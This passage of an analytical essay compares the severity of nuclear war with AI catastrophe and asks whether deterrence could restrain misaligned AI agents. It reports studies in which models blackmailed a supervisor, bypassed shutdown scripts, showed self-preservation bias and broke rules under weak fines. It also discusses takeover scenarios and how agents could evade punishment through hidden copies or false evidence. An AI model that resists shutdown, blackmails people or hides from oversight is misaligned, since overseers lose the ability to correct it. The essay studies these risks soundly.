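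Nuclear war also endangers the attacker. The enemy may retaliate, and soot from the enemy's cities would block sunlight from the attacker's crops. Leaders who believe in nuclear winter therefore have a reason to hold back even against an opponent who cannot retaliate. Leaders whose planners ignore it would have less reason to hold back, although the famine would be just as bad. Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine was extreme because it removed both limits.

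Physical limits would constrain the severity of a nuclear war even if nobody held back. Vermeer writes that launching every warhead would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* finds no credible scenario in which humanity fails to survive and repopulate the Earth. According to the paper, physicists wondered in 1942 whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was virtually impossible. People next feared extinction from fallout, which further study made look unlikely worldwide, and then from damage to the ozone layer.

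Forecasters on Metaculus were less sure. Their answers to three related questions, including one about the chance of extinction, give a rough severity curve for a very large war.

| Outcome of a war with more than 1,000 detonations | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 4 billion deaths within 10 years | 57% |
| Fewer than 400 million people alive after 50 years | 37% |
| Extinction within 50 years | 4% |

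The steep drop in the last row fits the argument about scattered survivors, but the limit depends on the number of weapons. In a reply to *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a commenter noted that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and could now afford many more. The commenter estimated the full cost of a weapon on an intercontinental missile at $50 million to $100 million. At that price, 10,000 more would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion, roughly one year of American military spending. A curve based on today's arsenals could therefore be out of date after another arms race.

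Another commenter, replying to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could leave survivors less able to cope with a later danger, or living under a permanent tyranny. That would be a reason to worry more about nuclear war, but it does not raise the number of people the weapons themselves can kill.

### Whether extinction requires intent

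RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer et al., 2025) starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tries to disprove it. The report examines whether an AI system could kill everyone and leaves aside whether the system would try.

For nuclear weapons, RAND considered a government that gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system that deceives leaders or feeds them false data, and one that seizes control of the weapons. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found no plausible way for any of these to lead to extinction. On this analysis, nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction by accident, and probably would not even if an actor wanted them to.

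The physical limit on how many people nuclear weapons can kill also applies to an AI system that uses them, since a warhead does the same damage whoever launches it. War aims also limit deaths in a nuclear war, but that limit does not carry over to an AI system, which might choose targets that no general would. An AI system could also cause harm without nuclear weapons, so the physical limit on nuclear deaths does not cap the number of people it could kill by other means.

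The RAND team was less reassuring about disease and greenhouse gases. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but someone would still have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. Making a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, could leave the whole Earth too hot to live on. The methods could also be combined, for example by launching nuclear strikes on towns that had survived a pandemic.

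The team listed four things an AI system would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance
- the ability to persuade people to help it, or to deceive them, without being caught

In all three scenarios, they concluded, extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

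That conclusion is convincing as long as people are still in charge and can respond. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a conqueror seldom needs to kill many people to gain control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked.

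The Dutch ratio is a poor guide to how many deaths a takeover would require, because it leaves out those who died in the fighting before the bombing and because Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. But the objection does show a gap in RAND's analysis, which covers only the killing of people who can still defend themselves.

An AI system might also cause extinction without aiming at it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers AI systems that take over and then expand industry as fast as they can. Their factories might boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials, killing people as a side effect. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt the first item on RAND's list. Such a system would still need some goal that people obstruct and enough power to ignore them.

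### Why the toll of an AI takeover might be very low or total

The toll from a misaligned agent may depend mostly on whether it gains control and whether human survival then gets in the way of its goal. If people stop it early, the harm might be limited to stolen money or some damaged machines. If it wins, people can no longer correct it, and it could eventually kill them all if its goal conflicts with their survival. A leader who wins a nuclear war has reasons to stop firing, because he wants people to govern and food to eat. An AI system has such reasons only if it values people or still needs them to run power stations and repair computers.

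In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects superintelligent AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it will kill less than 1 per cent of people, and a 29 per cent chance that humanity will go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. That leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. If half of humanity died in those middle cases, the average toll would be about a third of the population, but Levin considers a toll near that average unlikely.

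Levin argues that people would fight an AI system rather than watch the oceans boil, and would either defeat it or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. For example, hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He compares AI takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill close to half of the people on board.

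The point about defences is stronger than the one about airliners. People are spread across many places with different food supplies, unlike passengers in a single cabin, and wars and plagues have often killed only part of a population. The airliner comparison works only if the AI system reaches nearly everyone. It might do that by pursuing survivors or making the whole planet uninhabitable, but those are the steps that RAND identified as difficult.

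### Partial failures, rivals and spared populations

Greenblatt expects a wider spread of outcomes. He estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. In cases without extinction, about 35 per cent of people would die on average.

His main argument is that an AI system would give up very little by sparing people. Keeping them alive would very probably delay an industrial expansion by less than a year, and perhaps by less than a month. He thinks a system that could go on to use the resources of other stars would lose less than a billionth of what it would eventually control through this delay. Even a slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. The system might have picked up such a preference in training, or might expect to trade with aliens who wanted people kept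 alive. He puts the chance of at least a slight preference at about 85 per cent, and the chance that the system would still fail to protect people at about 20 per cent. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason.

A commenter on the post accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even a slight preference at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would cut the 70 per cent to about 10. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. Much of the expected death toll depends on the choice between 85 and 10 per cent, and nobody has observed a victorious AI system to base that choice on.

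Levin doubts that an AI system would care enough to spare some people but too little to avoid killing billions of others. Several AI systems could still kill billions and leave survivors, even if one alone would not. They might fight one another for resources and kill bystanders. Competition could also give each system more reason not to spare people, since slowing its expansion would leave it behind its rivals. An AI system might also release a pandemic before people stopped its attempt to take over. CISAC's comparison with nuclear winter describes another partial outcome, in which AI disrupts connected systems and the damage spreads unpredictably.

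*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) also suggests that takeover and extinction should have separate estimates. Freitas-Groff collected sets of past events that might resemble a takeover or an extinction caused by AI, and they made AI control over much of the world look far more likely than human extinction. He described the work as rough and dependent on subjective choices, so it is only a starting point for an estimate.

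### Ratios from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison of the two, though its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a fall to fewer than 5,000 people counted as extinction. The nuclear forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the AI forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the institute. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a measure of severity that does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

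| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe would be nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. The experts' forecasts imply that it would be about 3.6 times as likely. In both groups' view, then, nuclear war is a poor model for the severity of an AI catastrophe.

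However, the ratios do not support two sharp clusters. Even the AI experts' figures imply that about three in four AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Levin's numbers imply the reverse, with more than 1 per cent of people dying in 37 per cent of cases and near-total loss in 29 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the question behind the experts' figures covered any catastrophe caused by AI, not just takeover. Some forecasters argued that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places.

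The ratio of two medians can also differ from the typical person's ratio. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, and the AI experts were a different group, so some of the difference between the experts' ratios may reflect who was asked. The superforecasters' ratios are more comparable because the same 88 people answered all four questions.

The ratio also rises for later dates. From the superforecasters' figures, it is 1 per cent for 2030, 4 per cent for 2050 and 18 per cent for 2100 for AI, and 0.2, 0.5 and 1.9 per cent for nuclear weapons. Forecasters may have expected later AI systems to be better able to finish what they started, and later nuclear arsenals to be larger. They may also have had trouble distinguishing between tiny probabilities.

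The tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The AI ratio was about 5 per cent among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this and 8 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, both close to the nuclear experts' ratio. But the groups had 16 and five members, and skill at predicting colleagues' opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting human extinction. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so those results don't settle which group to believe.

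Newer forecasts cover the chance of catastrophe better than its severity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI remains only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The published highlights include no forecast of extinction, so they cannot be used to update the ratios.

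Experts seem to expect many smaller AI failures. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then was put at 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Some experts thought a smaller disaster would prompt governments to impose safeguards before a larger one could happen.

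## What deterrence requires of an opponent, and whether an AI system meets it

Experts who think nuclear war is unlikely often cite deterrence as the reason. That reasoning applies to AI agents only if the threat of punishment would restrain them too. Such a threat works only on an opponent that has something to lose and expects to keep it by not attacking.

### The arithmetic of restraint

An actor holds back when it expects to do worse by acting than by leaving things alone:

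s × B − p × C < R − q × C

Here s is the chance that the action succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, p is the chance of retaliation, and C is the harm retaliation would do to the actor. R is the value of leaving things as they are, and q is the chance of suffering the same harm even without acting. All six are the actor's own estimates, so Perimeter could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it.

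Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is thinking of seizing a neighbour's island. It has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the island is worth 50 to it. Peace is worth 10, and retaliation would be a loss of 100.

| Chance of retaliation if it acts | Chance of attack if it holds back | Value of acting | Value of holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −20 | 10 | Hold back |
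| 10% | 0% | 20 | 10 | Act |
| 50% | 40% | −20 | −30 | Act |

In the last row the threat is as strong as in the first, but the government expects a blow either way and might as well take the island. Rearranging the formula gives

(p − q) × C > s × B − R

so in this example the blow has to be more than 20 percentage points likelier after an attack than after restraint. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a simpler version, which compares only p × C with s × B. It leaves out what happens to an actor that behaves, and would wrongly predict restraint in the last row.

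If an enemy doubts that anyone would carry out a nuclear threat, p is close to zero. Doomsday machines were one answer to that doubt. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) offered another, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as sending forces into a tense area where either side might lose control.

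History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration of two climbers, roped together and arguing beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where anybody might slip. In the units of the island example, if the opponent would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, even a 3 per cent chance of war is an expected loss of 30, which is more than the 20 it hopes to gain. This kind of threat works only if both sides would suffer the disaster and both fear it.

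Deterrence by punishment therefore depends on four conditions:

- The opponent values something that the other side can harm, and values it more than what it would gain by acting.
- The other side can identify the opponent and reach it.
- The opponent understands the threat, believes it and takes it into account.
- The opponent trusts that it will be spared if it holds back.

### Terrorists as a test case

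After the attacks of September 2001, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence would not work on terrorists, and President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy took the same view. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) disagreed in *Deterring Terrorism*. They replied to the objections that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation.

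Terrorist groups usually act rationally, in that they rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Many adopted suicide attacks because such attacks had won concessions from democracies. An opponent need not be perfectly rational to be deterred, but its choices must depend to some extent on what it stands to gain or lose.

Willingness to die is a harder problem, but a large attack also needs financiers, planners and hosts, and many of them value their money and freedom. Threats can also work better early in a plot, when success is less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to a planner and that he faces a 10 per cent chance of a punishment as bad for him as losing 60, which is an expected loss of 6. If the plot has a 5 per cent chance of success when he joins, his expected gain is only 5, so he stays out. The same threat would not deter him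 on the morning of the attack, when the chance of success might be 80 per cent and his expected gain 80.

People willing to die for a cause may still be deterred by a threat to the cause itself. Trager and Zagorcheva note that many groups care most about a local conflict, in which a powerful outside state could help their enemies. Such a group may refuse to work with al-Qaida if the state stays out of the conflict in return. The threat to intervene works only together with the offer to stay out, which is the fourth condition on the list.

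The paper's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim rebel group in the southern Philippines that had let al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah use its camps. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the group's main base, but the group fought on. After September 2001, the United States and the Philippines threatened to have the group listed as a terrorist organization, and the American ambassador warned that its region could lose $30 million in aid. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the army intelligence about other militants.

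The governments used force against a smaller group, Abu Sayyaf. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island.

The contrast is suggestive, but two cases cannot settle the matter. Abu Sayyaf seems to have fought mainly for ransom money, so it had fewer political goals to threaten. The Moro rebels received offers as well as threats, and peace talks had begun years earlier, so nobody can say how much the threats achieved. Restraint can also be temporary. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a 1996 agreement in which the Lebanese movement Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Ten years later, Hezbollah seized two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and a month of war followed.

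They think the difficulty of locating a group to retaliate against matters less than it seems to. Some groups have known bases, and a state can set back a group's cause without finding every member, for example by arming the government the group is fighting. But they accept that deterrence fails against a highly motivated group whose wishes are exactly opposed to the state's, because no outcome is acceptable to both. Such a group may hold off for a while, but only to build its strength for a bigger attack. They think only parts of the al-Qaida network fit this description for the United States.

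### Whether an AI agent has anything to lose

Courts punish people mainly by taking their money or their freedom. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents value neither by default. Developers could try to make agents value both, but this could make them more dangerous as well as easier to punish, because an agent that cared about its own money might cheat its owner, and one that cared about its freedom might resist shutdown.

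How much an agent would lose by deletion, the apparent substitute for a death sentence, depends on its goal. The coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example has a reason to keep running only if nobody else will fetch the coffee. Some agents might even prefer to be off, and deletion would not punish them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will stop anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers the outcome of being shut down will press it itself.

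Copies weaken the threat further. If an agent cares only that some copy of it survives, a punisher has to destroy them all. Suppose investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, and finding one does not help them find the others. They have a 35 per cent chance of finding all of 10 copies and a 12 per cent chance of finding all of 20. In the island example, a threat needed more than a 20 per cent chance of being carried out to deter, so 20 copies would be enough to defeat it. Real copies might be easier to find together if they all ran in one company's data centre. A backup that nobody is running is harder to find, since it uses no electricity and sends no messages.

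The terrorism cases suggest threatening the agent's cause instead of its existence. Governments could threaten the Moro rebels' cause because the rebels had made it public. A misaligned agent has a good reason to hide its goal. Governments could threaten an unknown goal only by luck, or by threatening something that almost any goal requires.

### Which agent to punish

A ballistic missile leaves a trail that satellites and radars can follow back to a country, and the country cannot move. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine how much harder it could be to trace an attack by AI agents.

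In their story, set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, every surviving system reports that it followed instructions, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

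Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. One is tracing an action to a human who can be held responsible. The other is deciding where one agent ends and the next begins, given that copies may share a goal, have different goals or merge. Punishing the wrong agent does not deter the one that did the harm.

The inequality helps to explain why. Suppose one of 100 similar agents causes harm, and officials who cannot tell which one it was delete one at random. Every agent, guilty or innocent, then has a 1 per cent chance of being deleted. An agent that expects others to misbehave gains almost no safety by behaving well, so p and q are nearly equal. Deleting all 100 would not help, because it raises both to 100 per cent. Collective punishment could work only if the agents shared a goal and could restrain one another, in which case they would be more like a single opponent.

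Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state facing several terrorist groups could threaten to concentrate on the most violent one, so that each group tries to be less violent than the rest. They expect this to work because rival groups would not trust each other enough to coordinate. Identical copies of an AI agent might not have this problem, and any of them could accept deletion for the sake of the others.

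An agent could also leave false evidence that implicates a government or another company's system. Investigators might eventually work out the truth, but a threat deters less if the opponent expects them to blame the wrong party. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on an AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. That is plausible for such a system, but an agent that still rents computers under somebody's account is far easier to trace.

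### Belief, and the promise to spare

Understanding a threat is probably the easiest condition for an AI agent to meet. Language models can explain deterrence theory and follow written warnings. Believing a threat is probably harder, particularly for a system that has learned from its training data that developers often test models with invented situations.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) makes the unusual proposal of teaching AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which they live in a simulation whose overseer sees every plan and may end it if they do harm. Because the threatened penalty is the loss of everything in the simulation, a system would have no reason to resist when people shut down only that system. But by the paper's own account, the deterrent is only as strong as the system's belief in it. A capable system might well stop believing, and developers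 would then have lost the deterrent and taught the system that they deceive it.

The promise to spare an agent that behaves is also hard to make credible because companies retire their models when better ones arrive, however well the old ones have behaved, and retrain them in the meantime. If an agent expects people to replace it within a year anyway, it would lose only the remaining months by being deleted now. A state that complies with a nuclear threat normally expects to go on existing, but an agent that wants to preserve its goals may see no comparable future unless people offer it one through bargaining.

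Schelling's climbers, roped together near an edge, have no close counterpart either, because an AI agent might not share the danger. Leaders on both sides of a nuclear crisis need food, cities and living citizens, so a shared risk of war frightens them both. An AI agent does not eat, and it might survive the loss of a city if it had copies elsewhere. People could threaten to cut power to whole regions or disconnect large parts of the internet, but doing so would harm them immediately, while an agent stored on a backup could wait.

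### The case for an agent that can be deterred

Despite these obstacles, an AI agent still depends on the physical world. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents' need for resources, which might lead them to seek power, also lets people threaten them without knowing their goals. An agent that still relied on people for chips, electricity and repairs could lose everything it was working towards if it killed or alienated them.

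Arbel and colleagues want to use this dependence to give courts an identifiable target for legal action. They propose a type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and have a digital certificate for each action it took. A court could then take the company's assets without deciding how many agents had been involved. The systems in charge would have a reason to keep out any agent that might get the company fined. This could deter misconduct by agents that get their resources lawfully, but it would not deter one that steals its computing power.

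Deterrence also depends on an agent's ambitions. An agent that wants to keep a modest project going, and expects people to allow it, would risk a lot for little gain by attacking them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the choice as a trade-off involving the chance of being shut down, the agent's losses in a conflict and how much it cares about the future. The paper concludes that a sufficiently far-sighted misaligned agent will choose confrontation however large those losses are, as long as they are finite.

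A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what causes this result. An agent gains 1 for each month it runs and has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down each month. If it confronts people, it has a 50 per cent chance of running forever and a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing. A short-sighted agent values each month at 90 per cent of the one before, and a far-sighted agent at 99 per cent.

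| Agent | Accept the monthly risk | Confront people | Behave, with no risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Far-sighted | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The short-sighted agent narrowly prefers to accept the risk of shutdown. The far-sighted one would rather fight, but it would hold back if good behaviour removed that risk. In this example, it fights because it risks shutdown however well it behaves. People have good reasons to keep the power to shut down any system, even one that has behaved well so far, so they could not honestly promise to remove the risk in return for good behaviour, as the last column assumes.

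An AI system's dependence on human labour may also be temporary. An agent that expects robots to run the power stations in ten years could behave well until then, much as Trager and Zagorcheva expect an undeterrable group to wait while it builds its strength. People could still use the delay to examine the system and improve their defences.

### Models facing replacement or shutdown

Researchers have begun to test how models react to the prospect of being shut down. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which Thorstad describes, the company's Claude 4 had access to a fictional firm's emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

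Here it was the model that made the threat, and the supervisor had something to lose. The study also found other harmful behaviour in staged corporate settings, including leaks of confidential information. It shows that a model can find and use leverage over a person, but not how often one would do so outside a scenario that combined a deadline with a secret it could use. The models also behaved differently depending on whether they seemed to think the situation was real.

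The supervisor also planned to shut the model down whatever it did, not as punishment for bad behaviour, so the model had nothing to gain by restraint. The same is true of most later tests, so they are better evidence of how models respond to provocation than of whether they can be deterred.

Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

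Thorstad objects that this was a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the remaining problem came from one model. A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind strengthens his case. They tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that feared deletion should have resisted more after learning this. The models seem mainly to have been trying to finish their task, though the explanation may also have convinced them that the request was serious.

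Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent judgments about replacement instead of open resistance to it. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better AI system could replace one already in use. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as its possible replacement. The researchers counted a model as biased when it recommended keeping the existing system while in that system's role, but recommended switching while in the replacement's role.

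Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. In the old system's role, models often invented costs of switching that they dismissed in the other role. Giving some models more time to reason reduced the bias, but a few also noticed that they were in a test.

The method's weakness is that a model may simply argue for whichever role it is given. Migliarini and colleagues reply that when the improvement was large, models with no role mostly agreed with those in the replacement's role, so the distortion came mainly from the old system's role. That does not establish a wish to survive. A low score is not always reassuring either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by models with worse test results.

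In one variation of the experiment, describing the new system as a retrained version of the old one lowered the bias of two related Qwen models by 9 and 17 percentage points. Calling it a competitor raised the bias by about 5 points. If this reflects how models weigh replacement, the threat of a successor deters a model less when it treats the successor as a continuation of itself. That might be convenient for developers, but it would also reduce their leverage over the model.

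Models misbehaved far less in a more realistic test. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved method and a forbidden or questionable shortcut. In one task, a model had to save a training run before an automatic cost-control system ended it. The model could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these.

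Raising the stakes to critical did not change how often models took the shortcut, and adding existential language lowered the rate by half a percentage point. Blocking the approved method raised the rate from 2 to 18 per cent. Models usually tried the approved method first and took the shortcut when it failed, which suggests that the goal of completing the task influenced their behaviour more than any threat did. But the base rates are low, and the tasks were too short to reveal an agent with long-term plans.

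Results from a survival game depended heavily on the model and the wording. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two simulated agents were running out of energy and could attack or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in 17 per cent when the researchers told it it was playing a game. The five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each may rest on as few as six trials.

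Models may also protect one another. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions experiments in which models acted to preserve another model, and warns that choosing to keep a system running does not prove a motive. If this behaviour were common in real use, a threat against one agent could lead others to intervene even though nobody had threatened them.

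### Whether threats restrained or provoked the models

Fines come closer to testing deterrence, because they apply only to those who break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the rule's wording and the information the model had about enforcement. The small fine was $2,400 with an unlikely audit, and the large fine was $7,200 with a likely audit.

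A company that cared only about money would break the rule if it faced the small fine. With a 10 per cent chance of an audit, for instance, it would expect to pay $240 to save $2,400. Several models behaved this way. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule when the instructions mentioned no fine or the large fine, but obeyed in only 34 per cent of runs with the small fine. When the rule had neutral wording, mentioning a weak penalty reduced compliance in half of the models. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of nurseries that began fining parents for late pickups. More parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

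Not every model made such calculations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash always obeyed the firmly worded rule, with or without the small fine. Some of the others complied much more often when given evidence of real enforcement. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of runs with a neutral rule and a weak penalty, but in 92 per cent when shown that another company had been fined. Each condition had at most 25 runs, so the figures are rough, but a change that large is too large to be chance.

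The company, not the model, would have paid these fines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can weigh a threat on behalf of whoever they work for, and that a weak threat can be worse than none. It is little evidence that a model would give up its own goals to avoid harm to itself.

Games with punishment give a less encouraging result. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone, and in some versions they can then pay to punish others. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language models by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 11 models and found that contributions fell furthest among the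 models that spent the most on punishment.

Badly aimed punishment seems to explain the decline better than revenge does, since models that were punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. If players punish generous and selfish members alike, p and q are about equal, and paying into the pot does not protect a player from punishment. The models can reason about future punishment in some settings. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents commonly stopped contributing in the last round, and one explained that nobody could punish it any more. An opponent restrained only by the threat of punishment would do the same, although many textbooks in the models' training data also recommend this move.

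By contrast, *Deviant Machines* (2026) examines recorded cases of real misconduct by AI agents, some involving 10 to 34 hours of sustained effort, and finds no sign that the agents anticipated a penalty. This is compatible with the results from the games, where every player knows about the punishment from the rules. An agent that does not expect a penalty cannot weigh one, so these cases provide little evidence about how the agents would have responded to a clear and believable threat.

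Developers penalize models during training, but this works differently from a threat. A low score changes the model's later behaviour whether or not the model expected it. *Deviant Machines* warns that such penalties can change the form of misconduct, or make it harder to see, without ending it. The paper therefore recommends keeping the signals that developers penalize separate from those they use for monitoring.

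## Bargains, defences and threats against developers as substitutes for deterring AI

If people cannot rely on punishment to restrain a misaligned AI agent, they could try to make peace more valuable to it or make an attack less likely to succeed. Governments could also threaten one another to prevent anyone from building such an agent. All three ideas come from the study of conflict between states.

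### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to ask what humans and a misaligned AI system would do if each could try to disempower the other. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which could win or lose a conflict. By law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want to shut it down and replace it, and courts and police will support that decision. The shutdown benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk that the system fights back.

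In the model, humans and the AI each either attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently stopping people from interfering. Each cell lists the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

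If the AI attacks, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better in both cases. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties would not change the AI's choice, because it already expects people to shut it down.

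The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size. It crucially assumes that attacking a peaceful opponent yields more than peace. This assumption is less plausible for an AI that still needs people to run its power stations. If such an attack were worth only 2,000, each side would do best by copying the other, and peace could last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model is a good argument that conflict could be rational for both sides, but it gives no probability of conflict.

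### Contracts and property for AI systems

Lawmakers could give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make a system work for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans would get 3,500 from an AI that obeys, and the AI would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But this right only moves value from people to the AI, and there may not be enough to move. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to expect people to withdraw the right once it became inconvenient.

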